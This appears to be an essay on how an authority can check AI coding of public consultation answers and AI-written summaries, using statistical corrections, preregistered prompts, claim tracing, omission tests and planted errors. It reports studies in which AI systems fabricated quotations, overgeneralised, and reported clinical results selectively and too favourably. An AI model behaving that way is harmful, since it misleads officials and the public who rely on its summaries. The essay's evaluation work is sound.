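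Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using 100 human codes for each. On a misinformation dataset, the LLM was right 78% of the time, but the 95% interval around its uncorrected count contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. The corrected interval contained it in 96%. Typical error fell from 5.0 percentage points with human codes alone to 4.3 with the correction. On a hate speech dataset, where the LLM was right only 36% of the time, the correction only reduced the error from 3.7 points with human codes alone to 3.6.

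*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, which also changes which answers people check. The LLM gives a confidence score with each code, and a second model is trained on the first batches of human codes to predict the LLM's error from that score. Answers with larger predicted errors then have a higher chance of being checked. The final estimate weights each checked answer by the inverse of that chance and uses λ to limit the harm from bad LLM codes.

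In five tests with GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, 500 human codes chosen this way were as informative as 650 to 2,100 human codes chosen at random and used without the AI's. GPT-4o's codes did badly on their own. In a study of headlines about global warming, they reversed the direction of the result, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on that task than on any of the others.

| Method | Human codes | Other requirements |
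|---|---|---|
| **Prediction-powered inference** | Random sample | AI codes that don't depend on the sample |
| **Design-based supervised learning** | Any sample with known, nonzero selection probabilities | The whole corpus available before sampling; enough human codes to train a model |
| **Confidence-driven inference** | Collected in batches, more often where the model expects errors | Confidence scores that help predict errors |

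A consultation authority should probably start with one of the first two. The third would help little with a model like the transport department's, which was nearly always close to 100% confident. It also tailors the sample to one code, so the answers most worth checking for hardship may be of little use for checking "no card". Fang and colleagues give worked examples in Python and R of accounting for coding errors in later analyses.

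None of the methods can correct errors in the human codes. If the officials mistakenly count "£3 is a joke" as hardship, a correction will move the AI's total toward their count.

### How much corrections help with newer models

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested corrections with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B. It took datasets that people had already coded in full, revealed a few hundred of the human codes, and measured how far each method's group comparisons were from those based on all the human codes. The table shows the range across the three models for two of the datasets.

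| Typical error, in percentage points | Hate speech (300 comments checked) | Protest reports (450 checked) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's codes, uncorrected** | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
| **Human codes alone** | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| **Prediction-powered correction, without λ** | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| **Design-based supervised learning** | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |

The simplest correction did slightly worse than ignoring the AI, while design-based supervised learning did better. The uncorrected codes often came closest to the true values, because their bias was smaller than the random error from checking so few texts. This is a reason not to correct the codes when an AI is very good. But an analyst can't know that the bias is small without human codes, and estimates from uncorrected codes have no margin of error that accounts for it.

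Asking the model for probabilities cut the error of the prediction-powered correction by 3% to 21%, and that of design-based supervised learning by up to 4%. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave a protest report a 60% chance of belonging to a category, for example, the corrections used 0.6 instead of rounding to 1. Asking for probabilities costs almost nothing, so the authority should store them if its model supplies useful ones.

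Comparisons that depend heavily on a few texts need more care. In simulations by Yue and Vance, small random samples sometimes contained too few of the most influential comments. In the worst cases, 95% intervals from *PPI++* contained the true value only 55% of the time, and intervals from design-based supervised learning did so 79% of the time. Yue and Vance's method samples the influential comments more heavily, and its intervals stayed reliable with as few as 250 human labels.

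### How often AI coding leads to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured the problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 LLMs code the texts with several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the AI's codes with the one from the human codes.

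GPT-4o and the other best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. The 31% is the average of two error rates. When the human codes showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed one in 26% of cases. When the human codes showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's codes missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Choosing conclusions at random would be wrong about 62% of the time on this measure.

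The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some tasks about ideology and framing. It was highest for differences near the threshold of significance. Higher F1 scores lowered it somewhat, but one task had a 50% risk despite an F1 of 0.93. High agreement between human coders did not predict a low risk.

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using human codes. Using only human codes for 100 randomly chosen texts, analysts would have reported a false difference about 10% of the time. Adding the AI's codes for the remaining texts, without correction, raised that to between 30% and 40%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it, but the corrections missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human codes and no AI, the overall risk of error was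 about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the AI.

The missed effects are partly a result of the comparison. Uncorrected AI codes detect more real differences because their margins are too narrow, which also makes them produce many false ones. The success of human codes alone is harder to reconcile with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues report. Their guarantee that adding the AI's codes can't make the estimate worse holds only for large samples, and a narrower margin doesn't always change whether a result is significant. The authority can avoid relying on either finding by publishing the estimate from human codes alone alongside the corrected one.

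The 31% is not an estimate of the share of published studies that are wrong. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without some keyword, and real researchers may choose their questions more carefully. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human codes as correct and dropped texts on which the coders had disagreed. When a difference is close to the significance threshold, even a second team of people might reach a different conclusion.

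In *Language Model Hacking*, a reply on his website, Card calls the results "extremely useful and important" but thinks they leave some questions open. He notes that a second team, at Purdue University, also found that researchers have considerable latitude to produce the result they want. Nobody appears to have repeated all 37 tasks with the models of late 2026. The 31% may well be lower with these models, but Haiku's false trend shows that the problem still exists.

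### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily someone could cheat by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, someone could have produced a false difference 70% of the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* says that changing prompts until one gives the desired result is like p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant.

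An official can bias a count without meaning to. Suppose an official tries six prompts and gets hardship counts ranging from 14% to 31%. The official keeps the prompt whose count seems most plausible, which is likely to be the one closest to what the authority already believed.

The authority can prevent this by publishing a short plan before it sees any counts. The plan should name the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the groups it will compare, the sampling method and the correction. Fang and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance how much agreement with human codes is enough for the intended use. The officials can still try any number of prompts on the answers set aside for tuning, as long as they choose between prompts by how well the results match the human codes and not by the totals.

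*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which researchers register their prompt and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterward, so nobody can have tuned the prompt to that model. In a test, six of the seven configurations that had produced false results on an earlier model did not do so on the next one. That is a small sample, and the approach can't remove a bias that models share. All seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often, so a new one might well repeat the false trend. A consultation with a deadline also can't wait for a new model.

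A fixed configuration may also stop working. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire their models, after which nobody can rerun the coding. The authority should therefore keep the AI's code for every answer, the human codes, and each answer's chance of being sampled, so that anyone with these records can recalculate the corrected counts without the model.

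The final report should list every configuration the officials tried, including those they rejected, with the count and group differences each produced. If the six prompts gave hardship counts from 14% to 31%, readers should see all six, each with a corrected figure calculated from the same blind-coded sample. The corrected figures should be much closer together than the raw ones, because the same human codes correct them all. Close agreement among the raw counts would be weaker evidence, because different models and prompts can share a bias.

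## Checking themes and written summaries

Most of the transport authority's board will read only the two-page summary, so accurate counts will do little good if its sentences are wrong. Looking for answers that support each sentence can catch inventions and exaggerations, but not omissions. For example, the summary leaves out the complaint of the 600 people who pay twice because they change buses, and checking the sentences it does contain won't reveal that. To find omissions, someone has to start from the answers and look for their points in the summary.

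### From the summary to the answers

The officials begin by splitting the summary into single claims. "Respondents feared losing their jobs because they could not afford the fare" contains three: people feared losing their jobs, they could not afford the fare, and the fare was the reason for the fear. An LLM can do the splitting. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI summaries of novels, used GPT-4 to write each claim so that it made sense on its own. The researchers checked 100 of these claims, and all came from the summaries. An LLM could still leave a claim out, so an official should compare the list with the summary.

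Splitting a summary before checking it matters because people who judge it as a whole may pass it when most of it is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five LLMs judge each sentence separately in four collections of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful to their sources. All five flagged an error in 2% to 40% of the summaries people had labeled faithful, depending on the collection. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had passed, which is a reason to check individual claims instead of sentences.

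Next, the officials find the answers behind each claim. *RAELM* (2026), an interview study about a method for designing software, links every finding to a verbatim extract and a participant's identifier. The authority can ask the AI to do the same, but someone has to read the cited answers, because they may not support the claim. A two-page summary might contain forty claims, which is few enough to check them all.

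A program can check each quotation by searching the cited answer for the exact words, ignoring only spacing and the style of quotation marks. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program checks that all the parts appear in order in the same answer. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), a coder rejected an AI tool's near-verbatim phrase and insisted on the participant's own words. Such strictness does little harm, since a failed match only means that someone has to look at the answer.

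A failed match doesn't always mean the AI invented the quotation. In the study by Jowsey and colleagues, an average of 58% of the quotations in Copilot's analyses were fabrications, but only 79% of the quotations in the human researchers' analyses were correct. (The team published a *Correction* later in 2025, and anyone reusing these figures should check them against it.) De Paoli found that the published human analysis he used for comparison had cut a quotation short, added a comma and removed an ellipsis. The authority should run its own staff's quotations through the same program.

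A quotation can also match the source exactly and still mislead. Suppose the summary quotes someone as writing, "I'm all for going cashless." The full answer is "I'm all for going cashless once everyone has a card, and my mum doesn't." A checker would catch this only by reading the whole answer.

Finally, the officials check words such as "most", "many" and "few" against the corrected figures. They also need to check which group each word describes, or they will miss errors like the false claim that "most respondents" opposed the end of cash. It helps to define these words beforehand. For example, the authority could allow "most" only when the whole confidence interval is above 50%, so 52% with a margin of three points would be reported as "about half".

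Sentences without such a word need the same check. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) gives the example "children like sweets", which may refer to some, most or all children. It counts a summary as overgeneralizing if it contains a general conclusion that the original text doesn't. "Passengers want to keep cash" would fail that test. So would a sentence that turned a description into a recommendation, such as one reporting that 4,000 people asked for a discount scheme when they wrote only that they couldn't afford the fare.

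### A true paragraph with the wrong emphasis

Suppose the summary contains this paragraph:

> Respondents welcomed the end of cash payment, which they expect to speed up boarding. As one wrote, "No more waiting while someone hunts for coins." Some said they have no card to pay with. Others said they could not afford the new fare.

The officials find answers behind every claim, and the quotation is exact. They then count the answers and the words.

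| Point | Answers | Words in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Welcomes the end of cash because boarding will be faster** | 150 | 25 |
| **Has no card** | 1,000 | 9 |
| **Could not afford the new fare** | 4,000 | 9 |

More than half of the paragraph describes a view that fewer than 1% of respondents expressed. The 1,600 people who opposed the end of cash appear only as "some" who have no card. A board member would conclude that the change is popular and that fares are a minor concern. A fairer version would be: "About 4,000 respondents (20%) said they could not afford the new fare. Of the 1,800 who mentioned cash, 1,600 opposed ending it (1,000 of them have no card) and 150 welcomed faster boarding."

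A summary doesn't have to give each point space in proportion to how many people raised it. The 600 people who pay twice may deserve a full paragraph, because the authority could solve their problem cheaply. But whoever signs off the summary should be able to justify giving any point much more or less space than its count suggests, and the summary should include the counts.

Errors of emphasis can be less serious than invented claims and still skew a summary. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of AI outputs about clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for unsupported claims and 2.71 for selective reporting. When the models reported selectively, they tended to present results too favorably. These scores are rough because there was only one annotator.

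Emphasis can also depend on where a passage is in the file. Jowsey and colleagues found that Copilot took its themes and quotations mainly from the first two or three pages of the data. Claude 3 Opus overemphasized the ending in at least a fifth of its book summaries, according to Kim and colleagues. The authority can test for this by listing where in the file the summary's cited answers appear. If half of them come from the first tenth of the file, the summary may mostly reflect the people who replied on the first day.

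### From the answers to the summary

To look for omissions, the authority draws 200 answers at random from the whole corpus. Two people who have not seen the summary or the AI's themes write down the main point of each answer in one line. They then read the summary and record whether it covers each point.

| Answer | Main point, written first | Place in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| "£3 is a joke" | The new fare is too high | Yes |
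| "I'd have to skip lunch to get to work" | Cannot afford the new fare | Yes |
| "I pay twice because I have to change at the hospital" | Changing buses doubles the fare | No, only "fares too high" |

Writing the points first keeps the summary from anchoring the readers. They also need a rule for points the summary covers only vaguely, such as asking whether someone who had read only the summary would know that anyone had made the point. That person would not know about the point in the third answer.

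About six of the 200 answers should contain the complaint about paying twice. If six do, that would suggest that between 1% and 6% of respondents share it, or roughly 200 to 1,300 people. Claim tracing can't produce this estimate, because the summary passes if all forty of its claims are true, whether the complaint it leaves out comes from 600 people or 6,000.

A two-page summary of 20,000 answers has to leave most things out. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who writes about technology and government, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. The authority can't learn from the test which omissions are acceptable, so officials should set a rule before they see the results. They might discuss every missing point that appears in three or more sampled answers, and any single answer that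 describes serious harm or raises a legal objection.

Wang and colleagues used a similar test on the themes they extracted from Americans' descriptions of their identity. They read 100 random answers for each of three questions and looked for ideas their themes had missed. The themes about race omitted discrimination, which 5% of the sampled answers mentioned, and the themes about sexual orientation omitted dating, which 9% mentioned. Doubling the number of themes from 32 to 64 captured many of the missing ideas but also produced more overlapping themes. An authority that limits its list of themes to keep it readable will therefore probably miss some ideas that appear in 5% to 9% of answers.

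### Matching two lists of themes

Another way to test a list of themes is to compare it with one an analyst has written independently. Yi and colleagues propose scoring the similarity of every human theme to every AI theme, then pairing them to maximize total similarity, using each theme at most once. From these pairs they calculate coverage, which is the share of human themes whose match is similar enough to count, and a novelty rate, which describes the AI themes with no human counterpart.

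Themes rarely match one to one, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. If each AI theme can match only one of the analyst's, an AI with fifteen themes can't cover more than 75% of the analyst's twenty, even if its themes include everything in the analyst's. This rule will often put an AI at a disadvantage if it writes broad themes, as the one in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* did. But allowing one AI theme to match any number of the analyst's is too generous, because "fares too high" would then count as a match for the complaint about paying twice.

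Comparing the passages behind the themes helps, as Yi and colleagues also suggest. Suppose the analyst and the AI each apply their themes to the same 1,000 answers. The analyst labels 30 answers "paying twice", and the AI labels 350 answers "fares too high", including all 30 of the analyst's.

- Share of the analyst's theme that falls inside the AI's theme: 30/30 = 100%
- Share of the AI's theme that the analyst's theme accounts for: 30/350 = 9%

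The officials should count the complaint as missed. The first figure alone looks like a perfect match, but the second makes it clear that the complaint is only a small part of a much larger theme.

A theme can also get scattered even when the overall match is good, as "power dynamics" did in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*. The authority should therefore check each human theme separately.

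When an AI theme matches nothing on the analyst's list, either the AI invented it or the analyst overlooked it. The transport department's theme precision of 0.50 couldn't distinguish between the two, but checking the passages can. Suppose the AI's list includes "fear of waiting after dark" and the analyst's doesn't. An official gives a third person the theme's definition and 60 shuffled answers, 30 of which the AI had assigned to the theme. If the third person also assigns 27 of those 30 to it, the theme is real and the analyst missed it. If they assign only two, the AI probably invented it. Unmatched human themes should go through the same test, since analysts can also see patterns that aren't there.

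Reviewers can also report gaps while they code by ticking "none of the above", as Consult's reviewers did for 4.5% of responses. That box would not have revealed the complaint about paying twice, because "fares too high" fits those answers, though badly. A second box for "a theme fits but misses the main point" would let reviewers flag them. Someone then has to read the answers flagged with either box and group them, because a total of a hundred could be a hundred unrelated remarks or one complaint that a hundred people share.

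### Contrary cases and participants' own views

Some claims are too broad to trace to particular passages. In Kim and colleagues' study, one reader could have cited 20 or 30 quotations for a general claim about a book. Another could tell at once whether an abstract claim was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. The analyst's theme that older passengers see the bus as their independence is also this broad. Finding ten answers that support it proves little, because a collection of 20,000 will contain ten that support almost any theme.

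Looking for answers that contradict the theme is a better test. *RAELM* did this systematically by recording whether each extract endorsed or criticized the paper's method. Of 1,057 extracts that expressed a judgment, 45% endorsed it, 41% criticized it and 14% were mixed. A summary that quoted only the endorsements could still have had a source for every claim. For the independence theme, the authority could search for answers from older passengers who welcome card payment or say they rarely take the bus, then read a random sample of older passengers' other answers in case the search missed any. If many of the contrary answers come from people who already pay by card, the analyst might narrow the theme to those who don't.

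The authority can also ask respondents to check the summary. It could invite 200 randomly chosen people who left contact details, show each of them their own answer beside the summary, and ask where their point appears. They know what they meant better than any official does. Noveck wants people to be able to contest how a summary represents them, and this would let some of them do so. However, the people who reply may be unusually engaged or annoyed. Some may also object to an accurate summary because they dislike the majority's view, so the authority should ask whether their point appears, not whether they agree with the summary.

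*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a version of this on a large scale, recruiting 4,500 Americans to judge 750 summaries of public opinion. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated how well a summary represented it. These people had not contributed to the text being summarized, so a low rating could mean either that the LLM left out their view or that nobody in the original group held it. Asking the people who wrote the original text would remove that ambiguity.

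### Studies of long summaries

Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels and had them check 3,158 claims from 130 AI summaries. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole.

| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 91% | 52% |
| **GPT-4** | 78% | 65% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 78% | 81% |
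| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 72% | 85% |
| **Mixtral** | 69% | 65% |

All five models are out of date, but the table is still good evidence that a summary needs to be tested for both faithfulness and omissions. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally faithful, yet readers complained about omissions more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Even the most faithful model left out something important in about half of its summaries. The omission rates in the second column may be too low, because readers mentioned omissions only if they thought of them. This method also depends on people who know the whole text, and nobody has read all 20,000 answers about the bus fare.

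In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by planting the information. They had LLMs write collections of about 100 documents, with each planted point in at least five of them, so they knew what a good summary should contain and which documents it should cite. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were given a whole collection at once, they scored below 20% on a combined measure of coverage and citation, compared with an estimated 56% for people. Current models would probably do much better, but the method is still useful. The authority could add 200 invented answers about an imaginary problem to a copy of its corpus and check whether the summary mentions the problem. The invented answers should vary in wording and length, or they will be easier to notice than real ones.

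A later study of book-length summaries, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), reports much lower faithfulness than Kim and colleagues do. The share of faithful sentences ranged from 15% to 67% across six models and different types of book and content. Among sentences about stories, those that matched none of the book's key facts were the least faithful, averaging 27%. The authority could therefore start by checking the summary's incidental details. The figures don't show that models got worse, because the two studies used different books and a single bad claim can make a whole sentence count as unfaithful.

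Summaries of opinions can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had LLMs summarize 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives, then used a scoring model to rate how well each opinion was represented, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who believed their view differed from most Americans' scored up to 0.08 lower than others on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that a program identified as having unusual content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. The two groups barely overlapped. An authority checking whether a summary omits minority views should therefore look for unusual reasons as well as unpopular positions. For example, someone might oppose the fare rise like everyone else, but because of its effect on a school trip.

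*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes earlier evidence that a system can suppress minority views and still produce summaries that are similar in meaning. A high similarity score between an AI's summary and a human one is therefore weak evidence that the AI's summary has kept minority views.

### AI claim checkers

People can check forty claims by hand, but an organization that publishes hundreds of summaries may want an AI to do it. Because most claims are true, the AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it catches false ones. Kim and colleagues tested LLM checkers on 723 claims, of which 69 were unfaithful. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.96 on the faithful claims but only 0.58 on the unfaithful ones. It caught none of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries, although there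 were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

*CLIPPER* (2025) uses a stricter test. Each true claim about a book is paired with a false version that differs in a small detail, and a checker gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so one that approves everything scores zero. The authority could make such pairs from its own answers, for example "1,600 people opposed the end of cash" and "1,600 people opposed the fare rise", and test the checker on them before relying on it.

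### AI judges of omissions

Omissions are harder for an AI to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. In published audits by people, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues took notes they had checked against the transcripts and made flawed copies, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. LLM judges then scored both versions against the transcript, and the researchers measured how often the flawed copy got the lower score. Guessing would give 0.50.

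| Error in the note | Eight judge designs |
|---|---|
| **Added or altered fact** | 0.79–0.94 |
| **Removed fact** | 0.50–0.63 |

The judges did worse when they saw only one version, as they would in practice. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and automatically optimizing the prompt did not make the judges usable. In another study, which used a different task, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

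Giving the judge something specific to look for helped. One method had an LLM list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each was in the note. It caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that asked for the same steps caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most omissions. Newer judges with more time to reason might do better, since the eight original designs ran with the model's reasoning turned off and one design did somewhat better with a different family of models.

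The authority could use this approach on all 20,000 answers by having an LLM write down each answer's main point and look for it in the summary. Suppose it caught omissions and raised false alarms at the same rates as the single prompt, and that the complaint about paying twice is the only real omission. It would flag about 221 of the 600 answers with that complaint and about 1,203 of the other 19,400. False alarms would outnumber correct flags by more than five to one, but the correct flags would all be for the same missing point, so grouping the flags by point could still reveal it.

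*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a program that detects omissions without asking a judge for its opinion. It replaces one fact in the source, such as changing "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall further if the summary includes the fact. In a test on 80 pairs of summaries with and without a chosen fact, the program had a 0.76 to 0.83 chance of ranking a randomly chosen summary with an omission above one without, compared with 0.64 for the best other method tested. However, rephrasing the source also changed the probabilities, and adjusting for this lowered the program's figures to between 0.59 and 0.62. The program also needs someone to name the fact, so it could not have discovered the complaint about paying twice.

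### How to validate a judge

An AI judge, like an AI coder, needs to be tested against people who have not seen its verdicts, on answers that nobody used to tune its prompt. The 200 answers from the omission test would work, since two people have already recorded whether the summary covers each point. The authority should report how many of the missing points the judge finds and how many covered points it wrongly marks as missing.

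How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends greatly on what it is asked. Laban and colleagues gave LLMs a list of planted points and asked whether a summary covered each one fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores, close to the 0.77 between people, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, LLMs rated how representative, informative, neutral and suitable for policy a summary was, and no correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.4. The two studies used different models and texts, but their results fit Fox and colleagues' finding that judges do better with specific points to check.

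A prompt should also keep the criteria for coverage and faithfulness separate. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) scores the two separately, but its instructions for scoring faithfulness also include checking for the key points. A true but incomplete summary could therefore score lower on both, and a reader couldn't tell from the faithfulness score whether the summary contained invented claims.

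Human summaries can also be unreliable as a reference for checking AI summaries. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common problem in the larger of the two collections. A judge that learned from such notes would approve summaries with the same gaps. Judges also need written rules about what matters. When two LLMs graded the severity of each omission without a rubric, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18, while a different pair reached 0.66 with one.

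Few pairs of themes really match, just as few passages have a rare code. Two lists of fifteen themes form 225 possible pairs, of which perhaps fifteen are real matches, so the authority should report a judge's precision and recall for the matches alone. It should also include near misses in the test, such as "opposes the end of cash because they have no card" and "opposes the end of cash because of privacy". These share most of their words, but treating them as one theme would hide one of the reasons for opposition.

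Besides their blind checks, Spangher and colleagues checked their judges of public comments against the individual comments that the US communications regulator cited when it responded to the public about its 2017 internet rules. Their system recovered 88% of about 1,200 links between the regulator's responses and the comments it cited. This is stronger evidence than the 93% agreement they report between two LLMs, because both LLMs may make the same mistakes. But it tests only recall, because the regulator did not cite every comment it answered, so a link without a citation could be right or wrong.

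Their results also varied by subject. A smaller model that filtered possible matches had an F1 of 0.69 overall, but at least 0.73 for four agencies and below 0.1 for six others. Those six each had between 1 and 25 true matches in the test data, too few for a reliable estimate. A judge that worked on the transport authority's bus consultation may not work on one about cycle lanes, so the authority should test it again on the new answers.

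## Measuring what the human checkers miss

An official at the transport authority compares 300 of the AI's codes, chosen at random, with the answers they belong to and finds nine wrong. The AI's error rate in this sample is 3% if the official noticed every error. But people skim, get tired, and tend to accept a plausible code that is already on the screen. A checker's sensitivity is the share of real errors they notice, and the accuracy of the estimates in earlier sections depends on it.

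When human checkers miss some of the AI's errors, recall can look much higher than it is. In the test for missed medical appointments, officials checked 300 answers that the AI had left unmarked and found three it should have marked, which put recall at 62%. If the officials noticed only 60% of such answers, there were probably five among the 300, and recall was about 49%.

### Planting known errors

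The authority can measure sensitivity by hiding known errors among the real outputs. A colleague who does none of the checking prepares the test.

1. The colleague takes 20 other answers whose correct codes are settled and gives each one a wrong code.
2. The colleague shuffles these into the 300 real outputs, in the same format, and keeps a list.
3. The official checks all 320 as usual, without knowing which are planted or how many there are.
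4. The colleague counts how many planted errors the official caught, then deletes all 20 so that none ends up in the results.

Suppose the official catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, a sensitivity of 60%, and finds nine errors among the 300 real outputs. If nine is 60% of the real errors, there are 15, and the true rate is near 5%:

true error rate ≈ share of real outputs flagged / sensitivity = 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05.

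This holds if the planted errors are as hard to see as the real ones and the official never flags a correct code. The authority can have someone else recheck the nine flags for false alarms, which takes a few minutes. Without this recheck, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the official wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct codes, the formula becomes (flagged − *f*) / (sensitivity − *f*). The true rate is then 3.4% if *f* is 1%, and 1.7% if *f* is 2%.

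The 5% estimate is also imprecise. The official caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 36% to 81%, and found only nine real errors. Together, these counts give an approximate 95% interval from 2.4% to 10%. Planting 100 errors instead of 20 would only narrow the interval to between 2.6% and 9.7%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of real errors. At least a quarter of the codes in the file would then be wrong, which might make the official unusually alert. Checking more real outputs would narrow the interval more.

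Sensitivity also affects the upper limit on the error rate when a checker finds no errors. If the official had found none in the 300, the limit would be about 1.7% instead of 1%. To lower it to 1%, the official would have to check 500 and still find none.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

Planting errors that are too obvious makes checkers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Anyone will notice if the colleague attaches "late buses" to "£3 is a joke". The AI's real mistakes are more plausible, such as attaching "hardship" to the same answer. If the official catches 90% of the planted errors but only 45% of the real ones, the authority will adjust its measured error rate from 3% to 3.3%, when the true rate is 6.7%.

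The blind-coded reference sample is the best source of realistic errors because it includes mistakes that a reviewer looking at the AI's codes might easily miss, although it can't include mistakes that the coders also made.

The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose ten of the planted errors were codes wrongly added and ten were codes wrongly left out, and the official caught nine of the added codes and three of the missing ones. Overall sensitivity is still 60%. But if the nine real errors the official found were three added codes and six missing ones, the best estimate is 3/0.9 + 6/0.3, or about 23 errors. That is a rate of 7.8%, compared with 5% using the overall sensitivity. The higher figure is rough because there were only ten planted errors of each kind, but a single average would have been misleading.

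Omissions are hard to plant in a written text. Fox and colleagues found this when they made flawed copies of medical notes to test AI judges. Nearly a third of the facts they looked for appeared in more than one place in the note. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of the results. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. The panel accepted 114 of 151 attempts that deliberately left a trace. If the authority tests its summary checkers only with facts it could remove completely, it will learn little about omissions that leave a trace. It could also plant partial omissions, for example by deleting the main sentence about hardship and leaving a passing mention elsewhere.

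Checkers who know they are taking a test may try harder than usual. The authority could avoid this by planting a few errors in every batch and telling its staff, because they would then always be working under test conditions.

Experts can miss a large share of known errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not sufficiently address the errors. If the range of 13 to 15 comes from counting each error separately, sensitivity was only 25% to 35%.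 Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

### A census of AI-written clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, which a clinician then reviews and signs. Because of this review, a scribe that summarizes consultations does not count as a medical device in Great Britain. The safety of the notes therefore depends heavily on how reliably busy clinicians catch errors.

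In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote for 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. One scribe recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had prescribed. Another did not pick up a patient's name and called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

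Two clinicians checked samples of the findings blind. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the AI panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. Between them they accepted 45 of 46 items. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, this result doesn't show whether nearly all the findings are correct or the clinicians accept whatever they are asked to check.

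The 13 findings were a poor test of the clinicians, because the panel had rated them important and may have rejected real errors under its strict standard. The check needed planted false findings, such as a claim that a note omits an allergy it clearly records. If the clinicians had rejected the planted findings, their approval of the others would be much stronger evidence that they were correct.

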